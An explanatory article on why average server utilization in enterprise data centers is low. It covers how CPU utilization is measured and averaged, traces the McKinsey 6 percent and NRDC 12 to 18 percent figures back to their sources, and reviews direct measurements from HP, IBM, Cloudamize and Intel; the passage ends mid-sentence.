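# Low average server utilization in enterprise data centers

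## What does average server utilization measure?

Server utilization is the work a server does over a period as a share of the most it could do. One widely repeated estimate puts the average for servers that companies run themselves at 6 percent, and another puts it at 12 to 18 percent. These averages are relevant to how much electricity companies waste and whether a partly used server could run another program without a noticeable slowdown. Their meaning depends on what was measured and how it was averaged.

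An enterprise data center is a facility, or part of one, where an organization runs servers for its own needs, such as payroll, e-mail or a customer database. It may be a back room in an office or a rented hall. A hyperscale operator, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, runs very large fleets of servers under one management.

A server is a computer that provides data or services to other computers over a network. It usually has one or two processors (CPUs), each with many cores that can work on different tasks at the same time. The largest processors had reached 192 cores by 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Few business applications need that much capacity, so companies use virtualization to run several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on one physical server,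 called a host. Many companies have both hosts and older servers that each run a single application, and this mixture complicates any average.

### From one core to a yearly figure

CPU utilization is the share of time that a server's cores spend running tasks rather than waiting for them. The operating system records how the cores spend their time in a set of counters. The Linux manual page *proc_stat(5)* lists counters for time spent in ordinary programs, in the operating system itself, waiting for a disk or other device, and idle, along with a few more. Most are in hundredths of a second. A monitoring tool reads the counters twice and divides the increase in busy time by the increase in total time.

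In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *cpu load*, a machine spends 10.01 percent of a sampling period running programs, 2.92 percent in the operating system, 5.44 percent waiting for devices and 81.63 percent idle. Its CPU utilization is 12.9 percent, or 18.4 percent if the tool counts waiting as busy time. Tools shouldn't really count it, because the waiting figure is unreliable. According to the Linux manual, this is partly because the system gives a core another task while a disk request is pending.

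Measured utilization also depends on where the tool runs. If a virtual machine has two virtual cores and both are fully busy, a tool running inside it measures 100 percent utilization, but the same activity adds about 6 percent to the utilization of a host with 32 cores. The utilization of physical servers therefore has to be measured on the host.

Every utilization reading is an average over time, and averaging over a longer period hides more of the variation. A server that runs at full capacity for two hours each night and idles the rest of the day has a daily average of about 8 percent. Even one minute is a long time for a processor. Gregg (2017) points out in *CPU Utilization is Wrong* that a one-minute reading of 80 percent can hide bursts of 100 percent.

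To get from single readings to a figure for a whole data center, there is an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-5, from ISO (2017). At each moment *t* the operator adds up the CPU utilization *u* of all *N* running servers and divides by their number:

U(t) = [u₁(t) + u₂(t) + … + u_N(t)] / N

The operator repeats this for a year at equal intervals of one minute to one hour, then takes the mean of the resulting 8,760 to 525,600 values of U(t). The operator separately records the highest value and when it occurred. *N* excludes servers that the operator has powered off and servers that compute mainly on accelerators, the add-on chips that do most of the computing in AI systems. ISO intends the measure for tracking one data center's progress, not for comparing data centers, and this restriction matters when someone quotes a single percentage for all of industry.

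### Averaging over unequal machines

The formula counts every machine equally, regardless of size. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, pointed out that this causes problems once a company has virtualized some of its servers.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 workloads, each a program or set of programs that does one job. It has moved 900 of them onto 100 hosts, nine to a host, and the other 100 still have a server each. The hosts run at 40 percent utilization and the single servers at 5 percent. There are 100 machines of each kind, so the plain average is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 percent.

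Hosts tend to be bigger machines, though. If each host has four times the capacity of a single server, and a single server counts as one unit, the hosts make up 400 units, of which 160 are busy. The single servers make up 100 units, of which 5 are busy. The capacity-weighted average is 165 / 500, or 33 percent.

Both figures are correct. The plain average measures how busy the company's machines are, counting each one equally, and the weighted average measures how much of the computing capacity it bought is in use. A percentage published without its weighting could be either, and here the two differ by more than ten points. Most of the spare capacity, 240 of the 335 idle units, is on the hosts, which look reasonably busy, rather than on the nearly idle servers.

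An average also mixes underused servers with comatose ones. An underused server does a real job that needs little of its capacity. A comatose server is running but has done no useful work for a long period, often set at six months. A fleet of 100 servers with an average of 8 percent might consist of 100 machines at 8 percent each, or of 80 machines at 10 percent and 20 comatose machines at roughly zero. The owner can switch off a comatose server right away, but has to move an underused server's job elsewhere first, perhaps to a virtual machine. Switching off the 20 comatose machines would raise the average under the ISO formula from 8 to 10 percent without changing how much computing the company does.

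CPU readings alone are not enough to identify comatose servers. Backups and virus scans use processor time even on a machine no one uses, and a forgotten program can keep a server's CPU at 50 percent for a year without producing anything useful. Conversely, a server that prepares the quarterly accounts may look comatose for weeks.

### Average, peak, reserved capacity and electrical load

People use "utilization" for at least four different quantities, and three of them can differ widely on the same server. On a hypothetical host with 32 cores, an average of 3.2 cores are busy over a working day, so average utilization is 10 percent. In the busiest hour of the morning, 11 cores are busy, so daily peak utilization is 34 percent. The departments that own the virtual machines have reserved 24 cores, or 75 percent of capacity. An employee who asks for space on this host may therefore be told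 that it is 75 percent full, even though the monitoring screen shows that it is 90 percent idle on average.

A peak taken from hourly readings will generally be lower than one taken from readings every minute. A fleet's combined peak can also be much lower than the peaks of its individual servers. For example, if one server runs at 60 percent for the first half of the day and 10 percent for the second, and another does the reverse, their combined utilization is 35 percent all day. ISO asks operators to record the maximum of this kind of combined reading, which does not show how close any single server came to its limit.

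Server utilization is different from the share of a building's electrical capacity in use. That share can be high while the processors do very little, because an idle server still draws much of its full power. Load factor, which is easy to misread as the share of capacity in use, is average electrical demand divided by peak demand, so it measures how steady demand is. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a consultancy report that the data center company CloudHQ paid for, gives a typical load factor of 80 to 90 percent for data centers and 30 to 40 percent for homes. A building that draws a constant 5 megawatts through a 10-megawatt connection has a load factor of 100 percent but uses half of its connection.

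Smith and colleagues put the use of grid connections at around 50 percent. They attribute this to backup requirements and maintenance, and caution that the figure is poorly documented. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*, a news summary, gives an example of a site with a load factor of 90 percent that runs at about 72 percent of its true capacity, which would follow if its peak load were 80 percent of capacity. These figures all describe power, so a claim that data centers run at 80 or 90 percent does not contradict a claim that the servers inside them average 10 percent utilization.

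### Where CPU utilization misleads

Smith and colleagues define utilization as a server's average computing intensity over a year, as a fraction of the maximum possible. In their model of American data centers, they assume that this figure rises from 10 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2030 for conventional servers in enterprise data centers. Their definition measures how much work a server does, while CPU utilization measures how much of the time its processor is busy, and the two can differ in several ways.

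A server can be at capacity while its CPU utilization is low, because something other than the processor may be the limit. A database server can fill its memory while its cores are 8 percent busy, and a file server can saturate its disks or its network connection. Neither could do ten times as much of the same work, even with its processor mostly idle. A host may also run out of memory for new virtual machines long before it runs out of cores.

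A busy core may also be getting little done. The operating system counts a core as busy whenever it is running anything other than the idle task, even if the core is stalled waiting for data from memory. Memory is far slower than a modern core, and *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) explains that a core typically spends a large fraction of its cycles waiting for data. Gregg measured one system for ten seconds and found that it completed 0.78 instructions per clock cycle on a processor that could complete 4, which is 19.5 percent of its top speed. Real programs rarely come near that top speed, so the owner could not recover all of the remaining 80 percent.

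Processor designers use some of the waiting time by letting one core run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading. When one thread stalls, the core continues with the other. The operating system lists such a core as two, although the threads share most of the core's hardware, as *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) describes. Two threads therefore do more work than one, but usually less than twice as much. *Computing techniques* (2020) describes a calculation that took 277 seconds as a single thread and 15 seconds as 24 threads on 12 processors, a speed-up of about 18 rather than the 24 that the thread count would suggest.

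Threads that share a core slow each other down more when the machine is busier. *Understanding Cloud Workloads Performance in a Production like Environment* (2020) tested seven server applications with one thread per core and with two. The second thread doubled the requests served per second for four of the applications at 20 percent utilization, but for none at 50 percent, because the threads interfered with each other more often.

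Long (2025), in *%CPU Utilization Is A Lie*, compared reported utilization with the work completed in stress tests on a desktop computer with 12 physical cores, which the operating system listed as 24. At a reported 50 percent, the machine was doing 60 to 65 percent of its maximum work in a general mix of tests, 65 to 85 percent in integer arithmetic and 80 to 100 percent in matrix arithmetic. In the matrix test, 12 busy threads could already use the cores' full capacity for that kind of work, and further threads raised reported utilization without adding any output. Clock speed also contributed a little to the gap, because the processor ran at 4.9 gigahertz when lightly loaded and slowed to 4.3 as more cores became active.

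The tests used one desktop chip under artificial loads, and Long warns that other processors may behave very differently. Still, they give a rough idea of the error at the low readings typical of company servers. If work rises linearly up to a 50 percent reading, a reported 10 percent would correspond to 12 or 13 percent of maximum work in the general tests and 16 to 20 percent in the matrix test. A lightly used server therefore has somewhat less spare capacity than its reading implies, perhaps much less for some kinds of work, though it is still lightly used.

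Long recommends measuring work directly. The operator tests how much a server can do before errors appear or responses become unacceptably slow, then reports its current output as a share of that amount. This is a better measure, and it is quite practical for a single important service. But a company with several hundred applications would need several hundred tests, and would have to repeat them whenever the software or hardware changed. Operating systems already report CPU utilization, which is largely why figures for whole fleets rely on it.

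## Where do the figures of 6 percent and 12 to 18 percent come from?

The 6 percent figure comes from a report the consulting firm McKinsey presented in April 2008. The range of 12 to 18 percent comes from a report NRDC published in August 2014 with Anthesis, a sustainability consultancy. McKinsey used data about actual data centers. NRDC and Anthesis took their range from earlier publications, at least one of which gives a different range.

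### McKinsey's report of 2008

McKinsey released *Revolutionizing Data Center Efficiency* jointly with the Uptime Institute, a research and advisory organization for companies that run data centers. According to GreenBiz's *Corporate Execs Must Take Charge of Green IT, Report Says* (2008), they presented it at the institute's 2008 symposium, and much of the report's advice was for senior managers. It recommended, for instance, that companies put one executive in charge of energy and work out the full cost of owning a new server before buying it.

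A 2008 press article, *Data Centers Are Becoming Big Polluters*, gives the McKinsey report's two best-known figures. Servers used 6 percent of their capacity on average, and data center facilities as a whole ran at 56 percent of their peak. The article names the Uptime Institute as the source of McKinsey's data.

McKinsey combined both kinds of utilization in a new metric, Corporate Average Data Center Efficiency, or CADE. The model for it was the American fuel economy standard for car makers, as Engineered Systems' *What's Your CADE?* explains. CADE multiplies four percentages:

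CADE = facility utilization × facility energy efficiency × server utilization × server energy efficiency

Facility utilization is the computing equipment's electrical load as a share of the load the building can support. Facility energy efficiency is the share of the building's electricity that reaches the computing equipment rather than cooling and other overhead. Server utilization is average CPU utilization, so the 6 percent is probably an average of CPU readings. The 56 percent is probably facility utilization, which describes the building and its power supply, not how busy the servers are.

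If half of a building's electricity reaches its servers, and the servers' own energy efficiency is set at 100 percent for simplicity, McKinsey's two averages give a CADE of 0.56 × 0.50 × 0.06 × 1, or about 1.7 percent. Raising server utilization from 6 to 12 percent would double this to 3.4 percent. McKinsey wanted companies to double their data centers' efficiency by 2012. By this measure, a company could have met the goal just by doing the same work on half as many servers, if it filled the freed space or gave it up. The low server figure was central to McKinsey's argument because no other factor in the formula left nearly as much room for improvement.

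Later in 2008 McKinsey published a more detailed article about one media company. It had analyzed nearly 500 of the company's servers and found that almost a third had utilization below 3 percent and nearly two-thirds were below 10 percent. The company used none of the available software for tracking utilization. McKinsey also said that in many organizations a server often ran only one application, so its figures describe a time when many companies had virtualized little.

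The article doesn't give an average for the media company, but we can make a rough estimate by treating its servers as three equal groups: below 3 percent, between 3 and 10 percent, and 10 percent or more. If the first group averaged 1.5 percent and the middle group 6.5 percent, the busiest group would have to average just 10 percent for the overall average to be 6 percent. Since 10 percent was the minimum for that group, its average was almost certainly higher. If it was 20 percent, the company's overall average would have been about 9 percent. The media company was therefore probably a little busier than McKinsey's average company, although most of its servers were still nearly idle.

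In the same article, McKinsey estimated that daily server utilization worldwide generally "tops out" at 5 to 10 percent. This could mean that the daily average rarely exceeds 5 to 10 percent, which fits well with an overall average of 6 percent. It could also mean that utilization peaks at 5 to 10 percent each day, in which case the average would be even lower. The first interpretation seems more likely, because a daily peak of 10 percent would be extraordinarily low for a server that does any real work.

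The 6 percent figure may also come from an unrepresentative sample. Companies that share data with the Uptime Institute or hire McKinsey may be better managed than others, or they may have called in advisers because they had a problem. The figure is evidence that very low averages were common in the data centers McKinsey and the institute knew in 2008. It is weaker evidence about small companies with a few servers in a back room, which are less likely to appear in such data.

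### NRDC's three sources

Six years later, NRDC and Anthesis published *Scaling Up Energy Efficiency Across the Data Center Industry*, based on a literature review and more than 30 interviews with people in the industry. Interviews are a reasonable way to study the report's main subject, which was why companies fail to make cheap energy savings. One finding, according to NRDC's press release for the report, *America's Data Centers Consuming Massive and Growing Amounts of Electricity* (2014), is that in 80 percent of organizations the department that manages the data center does not pay its electricity bill.

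Interviews are much less suited to finding out how busy millions of servers are. NRDC acknowledged in the press release that nobody knew the full extent of the waste, because the industry lacked consistent metrics. The first remedy listed in Anthesis' *America's Data Centers are Consuming Massive Amounts of Electricity* (2014) was for data centers to adopt a simple measure such as average CPU utilization. Anthesis also wanted leading companies to publish the average for all their servers.

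The report cites three publications for the range of 12 to 18 percent: a 2010 article in the trade magazine InfoWorld, a 2013 article on the technology news site Gigaom, and a 2012 study by NRDC itself.

The InfoWorld article seems to be the one that Lowe (2011) discussed in *Has Virtualization Really Stalled?*, a post on his blog for IT professionals. The passage he quotes is about the adoption of virtualization and cites research firms and software vendors, whose numbers indicated that most large companies had tried virtualization but had not gone far with it. Slow adoption would help to explain low utilization, but the share of companies or servers that use virtualization cannot be converted into the share of processor capacity in use without knowing how busy virtualized and non-virtualized servers are.

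The Gigaom article did deal with CPU utilization. The blog Yellow Bricks describes what appears to be this article as a venture capitalist's argument that server utilization was still low and that Linux containers could raise it. Containers run many isolated programs on one operating system and usually need less memory than virtual machines. Yellow Bricks objects that CPU utilization is low for several reasons that containers might not change, including memory shortages, slow storage and deliberate design. An opinion article can cite good measurements, but it isn't a survey of servers.

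NRDC's earlier study, *The Carbon Emissions of Server Computing for Small- to Medium-Sized Organizations* (2012), twice gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, not 12 to 18 percent. The footnote for one mention cites a report to Congress by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the eScholarship archive lists as Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2008), *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*. The footnote for the other cites McKinsey. One of the sources for the 2014 range therefore draws partly on the consulting firm behind the 6 percent figure, though the numbers differ at each step.

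For the 2012 study, NRDC and the consultancy WSP modeled whether small organizations would emit less carbon if they moved their software to the cloud. The model compared four types of application in five settings, from a server in the office to a public cloud. NRDC and WSP based their utilization assumptions for each setting on whatever published sources they could find.

For office servers that run a single application, the assumed utilization was 5 percent in the worst case, 10 percent on average and 25 percent in a well-run server room. The 10 percent came from a report on virtualization by the market research firm Forrester and a design guide from a government energy laboratory. For virtualized office servers, the corresponding values were 6, 30 and 60 percent. The 6 percent is again McKinsey's figure, used here as the worst case for virtualized servers, although McKinsey had given it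 as an average for servers in general. The 60 percent came from VMware, which sells virtualization software and so had an interest in a high number.

NRDC acknowledged in a footnote that very little published data on utilization existed for each type of setting, and that readers should treat its figures as "indicative of trends and averages rather than measured data." The study still became one of three sources cited for a range that many readers later took as a measurement.

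Some of the same people and organizations were involved in several of these publications. Josh Whitney researched the 2012 study at WSP and co-wrote the 2014 report at Anthesis. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford, co-wrote the report to Congress, and NRDC thanked him for his help with the 2012 study. According to TechCentral.ie's *Data centres are the new polluters*, the Uptime Institute, which supplied McKinsey's data, contributed to or reviewed the 2014 report, as did Microsoft, Google, Intel and others. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between these publications weaker evidence than agreement between separate measurements would be.

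### The assumptions in the 2014 model

The 2014 report has a second set of utilization figures in an appendix on its estimate of how much energy data centers could save. NRDC and Anthesis divided American servers into five segments and assumed an average utilization for each.

| Segment | Servers (millions) | Assumed utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium server rooms | 4.9 | 10 percent |
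| Enterprise data centers | 3.7 | 20 percent |
| Multi-tenant data centers | 2.7 | 15 percent |
| Hyperscale operators | 0.9 | 40 percent |
| High-performance computing | 0.1 | 50 percent |

Multi-tenant data centers are buildings in which several companies rent space, and high-performance computing means large machines for scientific and technical calculations. To get an average for the country, multiply each segment's servers by its utilization, add up the results and divide by the total number of servers:

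(4.9 × 10 + 3.7 × 20 + 2.7 × 15 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50) / 12.3 = 16.6 percent

The average of 16.6 percent is within the range of 12 to 18 percent but doesn't confirm it, because the inputs are round numbers that NRDC and Anthesis chose after reviewing the same literature. They also warned that the model was rough. The result depends heavily on small and medium server rooms, which hold 40 percent of the servers and are the least well-documented segment. If their true utilization was 5 percent instead of 10, the national average would fall to 14.6 percent.

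The table's average of 16.6 percent covers hyperscale operators as well as companies' own servers, and the hyperscale operators raise it. Small and medium server rooms and enterprise data centers together average 14.3 percent. For enterprise data centers alone, however, NRDC's model assumes 20 percent, which is above the range that journalists took from the report. Anyone who cites NRDC for the claim that enterprise data centers run at 12 to 18 percent is therefore citing a range that its model did not use for them.

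### Are comatose servers part of the average?

The 2014 report also claims that up to 30 percent of servers are comatose. NRDC's press release is unclear about whether the range of 12 to 18 percent includes these servers, and the difference matters a good deal.

In the opening paragraphs of its press release, NRDC writes that up to a third of servers are no longer needed, while "many others" are badly underused and operate at no more than 18 percent of capacity. On this reading, the range leaves out comatose servers. Anthesis also separated the two groups in its announcement. In the list of key findings, however, NRDC writes that much of the electricity in American data centers goes to servers that operate at 12 to 18 percent of capacity. That sentence doesn't exclude comatose servers, but it doesn't give an average for all servers either. It could be true if half of the electricity went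 to servers in this range and the other half to servers well above or below it.

TechCentral.ie gives a third version, in which the typical server operates at no more than 12 to 18 percent and as many as 30 percent of servers are comatose. Most readers would probably take the 12 to 18 percent figure to be about all servers.

To calculate the size of the difference, suppose that 30 percent of servers are comatose, with zero utilization. If the other 70 percent average 12 to 18 percent, the overall average is 0.7 × 12 to 0.7 × 18, or 8.4 to 12.6 percent. If 12 to 18 percent is instead the average for all servers, the working ones average 12 / 0.7 to 18 / 0.7, or about 17 to 26 percent.

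| Meaning of "12 to 18 percent" | All servers | Working servers only |
|---|---|---|
| Average of working servers | 8.4 to 12.6 percent | 12 to 18 percent |
| Average of all servers | 12 to 18 percent | 17 to 26 percent |

These numbers are simplified, since the utilization of comatose servers is slightly above zero. The share of 30 percent was also an upper estimate. If only 15 percent were comatose, the first reading would give an overall average of 10.2 to 15.3 percent. Still, the choice of reading can change the average by up to about 5 percentage points, which is nearly the width of the range.

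On the first reading, NRDC's figure gives an overall average of 8.4 percent, which is also fairly close to McKinsey's 6 percent and within McKinsey's later estimate of 5 to 10 percent. On the second reading, the average server in the 2014 report is two to three times as busy as McKinsey's. People who combine the two figures into a range of 6 to 18 percent usually treat them as averages of the same thing, which they may not be.

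The 30 percent figure has much the same origin as the 6 percent figure. In *Our latest research on comatose servers*, Koomey credits the Uptime Institute and McKinsey with the estimate that up to 30 percent of servers in many data centers were comatose. Anthesis (2015) later provided some direct support, reporting that 30 percent of the physical servers were comatose in a sample of nearly 4,000 from customers of TSO Logic, a maker of data center software. If McKinsey's 6 percent average includes comatose servers, and their share was 30 percent, the working servers averaged about 8.6 percent utilization.

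### How the figures changed as people repeated them

Publications began changing the meaning of McKinsey's 6 percent average within weeks of its release. BizTech's *You've Got the Power* (2008) stated that most servers run at just 6 percent of capacity on average. Seven years later, an eWeek article about comatose servers credited McKinsey with finding that company servers rarely exceed 6 percent.

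These versions mean different things. If half of a company's servers run at 1 percent and the other half at 11 percent, the average is 6 percent, even though no server runs at 6 percent and half always exceed it. McKinsey's figure is also an average, not a peak, so a manager who read in eWeek that servers rarely exceed 6 percent might wrongly conclude that nearly all of a server's capacity is free at any moment.

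The numbers have changed too. By 2015 writers were citing McKinsey for a range of 5 to 15 percent, the same range NRDC had given in 2012. FinOps Weekly's article *You Moved to Kubernetes. Your CPU Utilization Is Still 10%* traces the history of low utilization to McKinsey in 2008 but gives McKinsey's figure as 6 to 12 percent. It adds that a New York Times investigation confirmed this in 2012. But the newspaper had commissioned its analysis from McKinsey, so this was a second estimate by the same firm rather than an independent check.

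These figures persist partly because writers have kept citing the same few estimates, though such articles present the persistence as a sign that nothing has improved. A figure from 2008 can't show whether utilization rose or fell afterwards. Two changes since then have opposite effects on utilization. Virtualization raises it by putting more work on each server, while faster processors lower it if the work stays the same. In an example from NRDC's 2012 study, an application that takes up 5 percent of an old server may need only 1 percent of a new one. Only new measurements can establish which effect has been stronger.

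### The 2016 dispute over electricity

Two years after the NRDC report, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and other institutions estimated in a study for the US government that American data centers had used about 70 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2014. NRDC's figure for 2013 was 91 billion. The industry news site Data Center Knowledge concluded in *Activist Group NRDC Reacts to DOE Data Center Energy Study* (2016) that NRDC had grossly overstated the industry's consumption. The new estimate for 2014 was also 6.4 billion kilowatt-hours below NRDC's estimate for 2011, although the industry had grown in the meantime.

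The two sides also differed on growth. NRDC had expected consumption to reach about 140 billion kilowatt-hours by 2020. According to Data Center Knowledge, the government study found that growth was much slower than even its own researchers had expected, mainly because efficiency had improved.

NRDC accepted the lower figure. In *The Power of Efficiency to Cut Data Center Energy Waste*, it explained that the 2014 report had relied on industry analysts' estimates, the best information available at the time. It also noted that the new total was still about 1.8 percent of U.S. electricity use, and that consumption could start to grow faster again if companies stopped paying attention to efficiency.

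This dispute was about total electricity use and has little bearing on utilization. An estimate of the total depends on the number of servers, the power each one draws, and the extra power the building needs for cooling and other overhead. Utilization affects only the power per server, and not by much. NRDC's 2012 study put the consumption of an idle or underused server at 60 to 90 percent of its full power. If a completely idle server draws 60 percent, the low end of that range, and power rises linearly with utilization, then a server at 18 percent utilization draws 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.18, or about 67 percent of full power. At zero utilization, it would draw about 11 percent less than that.

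The gap between 91 and 70 billion kilowatt-hours is 23 percent. Even if NRDC had assumed 18 percent utilization for every server in the country and the true figure had been zero, that error would explain less than half of the gap. Most of the gap must have come from the number of servers, the power of each machine or the overhead of the buildings.

A lower total therefore doesn't imply that servers were busier than NRDC believed. In Berkeley Lab's more recent work, Smith and colleagues assume 10 percent utilization for enterprise data centers in 2014, half of what NRDC and Anthesis had assumed.

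## What do direct measurements of company servers show?

Several research teams have analyzed utilization readings from monitoring software on company servers. For ordinary business servers, the readings mostly point to averages between about 10 and 20 percent, which is above McKinsey's 6 percent and closer to NRDC's 12 to 18 percent. But utilization varies greatly between individual servers, and every sample leaves out part of the server population.

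### Readings from 2001 and a modeled saving of 79 percent

Around 2001, people in the industry often said informally that data centers used 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. In *Bounding the Resource Savings of Utility Computing Models*, Andrzejak, Arlitt and Rolia (2002) of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories had data to check this figure, taken from about 1,000 servers in six data centers on three continents. Software recorded each server's average CPU utilization every five minutes from September 2 to October 24, 2001.

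They tracked the 80th percentile of utilization for each data center, the level that 80 percent of its servers did not exceed, and did not publish an overall average. In hourly readings, that level was typically 15 to 35 percent. In the five-minute readings from one data center, half of the servers were below 10 percent at any given time, and about 5 percent were above 50 percent. The informal figure of 20 to 30 percent therefore fits this data center's busier servers better than its typical server.

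Andrzejak and his co-authors did not know how many servers each data center had in total, so their sample could include most of a data center's servers or only a small share. They also did not know which applications the servers ran. The readings stop in October, so they miss the end of the year, when retailers and accounting departments are often busiest.

The paper also reports a much larger figure from a model, in which sharing servers could cut the mean number of processors needed by up to 79 percent. Andrzejak and colleagues took 46 servers from one data center, sorted them into four groups with similar hardware, and used an optimization program to pack each group's recorded work onto as few processors as possible. The 79 percent reduction is for the best of the four groups, which had 18 servers, with every processor kept at or below 50 percent utilization. The program could move work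 to another server every five minutes without overhead, and it was given the demand in advance.

A company has to own enough processors for its busiest five minutes, so the peak number needed matters more to a buyer than the mean. When the program packed the work onto small shared servers and left it there, the peak fell by at most 53 percent. The company benefits from the larger reduction in the mean only if someone else can use the spare processors between peaks.

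The 79 percent figure also gives a rough idea of how busy the 18 servers were. On average, they needed 21 percent of their original processors, each at most half busy, so by this estimate their work filled at most about 10.5 percent of the original capacity (0.21 × 50). The true value was probably a little higher, because the model cut off any burst above 50 percent that would not fit.

### An average of 18 percent and the spread around it

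Ten years later, Birke, Chen and Smirni, two of whom worked at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, published a much longer record in *Data Centers in the Wild* (2012). They randomly selected several thousand servers on five continents, from data centers whose users included banks, drug companies, retailers and consultancies. The servers' monitoring tools had recorded CPU utilization every 15 minutes from June 2009 to May 2011.

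The average over the two years was 17.8 percent, near the top of NRDC's range. The standard deviation between servers was 18.2 percentage points, slightly more than the average itself. Many servers were close to idle, and the number of servers fell steadily at higher levels of utilization. Birke and colleagues found that an exponential distribution with a mean of 17.64 percent fitted the data well. Under that distribution, the share of servers with an average below *x* percent is approximately:

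F(x) = 1 − e^(−x / 17.64)

The formula gives a median utilization of about 12 percent, well below the average. About 29 percent of servers would be below 6 percent utilization, and 6 percent of servers would be above 50 percent. Only about 15 percent of servers would fall between 12 and 18 percent, so an average in that range describes few of the servers even when it is correct.

Average utilization also varied widely within the sample, from 7 to 25 percent across five unnamed countries. Servers running AIX, IBM's version of UNIX, averaged 21 percent. Linux servers averaged just under 7 percent, which is close to McKinsey's figure.

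Lower demand at night and on weekends explains little of the idle capacity. CPU load during working hours was only 1.08 times the load outside those hours and 1.2 times the load on weekends.

Average memory use was much higher than processor use, at 78 percent, but applications accounted for only about 30 percent of total memory. Most of the rest held copies of data from disks, which operating systems keep in otherwise unused memory to speed up access. The high memory figure is therefore weak evidence that these servers had no room for more work.

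Two choices limit which servers the sample can represent. It included only servers with complete records, which excluded every machine companies bought or retired during the two years. It also covered only UNIX-like systems, so it left out Windows, which many companies use for e-mail, file sharing and business applications.

### Virtual machines and Windows servers

The 17.8 percent average covers both physical servers and virtual machines. Physical servers alone averaged 12.2 percent. Over the two years, average utilization rose from 10.9 to 12.9 percent for physical servers and from 19.4 to 27.6 percent for virtual machines.

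Birke and colleagues concluded that virtualization doubled CPU utilization, but said the overhead of running virtual machines might explain some of the difference. Readings from virtual machines also do not show how busy their hosts were. The 12.2 percent figure is better for comparison with McKinsey and NRDC, who wrote about physical machines, though it too seems to describe machines with a single operating system rather than hosts of virtual machines.

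*Virtualization in the Private Cloud* (Birke, Podzimek and colleagues, 2016) covers a later dataset of about 90,000 virtual machines and their 8,000 hosts, which served more than 300 corporate customers. The dataset has readings for every 15 minutes from September 1 to 19, 2012. Average CPU utilization ranged from about 6 percent for virtual machines that stayed on one host to 9 percent for those that moved between hosts most often. Since 78 percent never moved, the overall average was probably close to 6 percent.

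Each host had an average of 10.8 virtual machines and 1.56 virtual processors per physical processor. Multiplying the virtual machines' utilization of 6 or 9 percent by 1.56 gives a rough estimate of host utilization, about 9 or 14 percent. This assumes that large and small virtual machines were equally busy, and it ignores the work of the virtualization software itself. It still suggests that a host could run about eleven virtual machines and remain roughly 90 percent idle.

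On about 35 percent of the hosts, the virtual machines together had fewer processors than the host itself. Some of the host's processors would therefore have been idle even if every virtual machine had used all of its assigned capacity.

These virtual machines were much less busy than those in the earlier sample, which reached 27.6 percent, and the operating systems may be part of the reason. The earlier sample had no Windows servers. *(Big)Data in a Virtualized World* (Birke, Björkqvist and colleagues, 2014) describes an IBM fleet of the same size that included Windows servers and used mostly VMware's virtualization software.

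Older benchmarking data also suggest that Windows servers were less busy. According to Computer Economics (2006), nearly 80 percent of UNIX production servers used less than 20 percent of their capacity during the main working shift. For Windows servers the share was over 90 percent. If utilization in both groups followed the same exponential pattern as in IBM's data, the average can be calculated from the share *p* of servers below 20 percent:

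average = 20 / ln(1 / (1 − p))

With *p* at 80 percent the average is about 12 percent, and with *p* at 90 percent it is about 9 percent. These figures are rough because the benchmarks came from a consultant's work with data centers over 16 years, and Computer Economics didn't report the number of servers or how the data were recorded. Still, they suggest that IBM's average of 17.8 percent would have been lower if its sample had included Windows servers.

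### How high do the daily peaks go?

Many servers with low averages are busy for part of the day. Birke and colleagues also had readings for every minute of the first week of May 2011. They defined a server's daily maximum as the 95th percentile of these readings, which is the level it exceeded for 72 minutes of the day. More than 40 percent of the servers had a daily maximum above 50 percent, and more than 15 percent had one above 80 percent.

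These peaks limit how much work a company can consolidate onto fewer servers. Birke and colleagues calculated from average utilization alone that consolidation could improve efficiency about sixfold at most. They noted that the actual gain would be much smaller because the remaining servers would also have to handle the peaks.

Zheng and Bohacek (2022), in *Energy Savings When Migrating Workloads to the Cloud*, used more frequent readings from a larger sample. Their data came from Cloudamize, a cloud migration company where both worked, and covered more than 40,000 physical and virtual machines in about 300 data centers between May and August 2016. Software recorded each machine's CPU utilization every 20 or 30 seconds for at least 14 days, and for 21 days on average.

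Zheng and Bohacek wanted a peak measure that a single unusual event would not distort. They smoothed the readings over five minutes, took the highest smoothed value for each day, and used the 95th percentile of these daily values. For a machine with 21 days of data, this is roughly its second-highest daily peak.

If a server that normally runs at 10 percent jumps to 100 percent for one minute, the smoothed value reaches only 28 percent. If a nightly backup keeps the same server at 70 percent for 20 minutes, its peak is 70 percent, although its daily average is still about 11 percent. The measure therefore captures regular jobs that last several minutes or more but mostly smooths out short bursts, which may still slow the server's responses to users.

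By this measure, peaks were often fairly low, though a significant minority of machines had high ones. Zheng and Bohacek show the results as distributions and do not give an average for the whole sample. They also found that machines with processors released since 2013 typically had lower peaks than machines with older processors. They attribute this to hardware replacement cycles, in which a company buys more capacity than it needs, gradually fills it over several years, and then buys again. If they are right, the average utilization of a sample depends partly on how recently its companies bought servers.

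The sample has a selection bias because every company in it was considering a move to the cloud, but it is hard to tell which way the bias goes. Companies with nearly full servers may consider the cloud when deciding whether to buy more, but companies paying for many idle servers also have a reason to move. Two or three weeks of readings can also miss a yearly peak, and Cloudamize had a commercial interest in showing that companies' own servers were oversized.

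### Why did Intel's chip-design servers average 85 percent?

Some company servers are heavily used. In *Increasing Data Center Efficiency with Server Power Measurements*, Giri and Vanchi (2010) reported that Intel's roughly 65,000 servers for chip design averaged 85 percent utilization. IBM's later dataset was several times smaller, with 8,000 hosts.

The main reason is probably the kind of work. Andrzejak and colleagues distinguished batch work, which needs a server for a certain time and then ends, from business applications, which need one continuously but at varying levels. Much of chip design consists of simulations and other batch jobs. Engineers submit them to a queue, and scheduling software starts the next job whenever a server becomes free. A job can usually wait an hour without harm, whereas an online shop has to respond within seconds, so it needs enough free capacity for whenever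 customers arrive.

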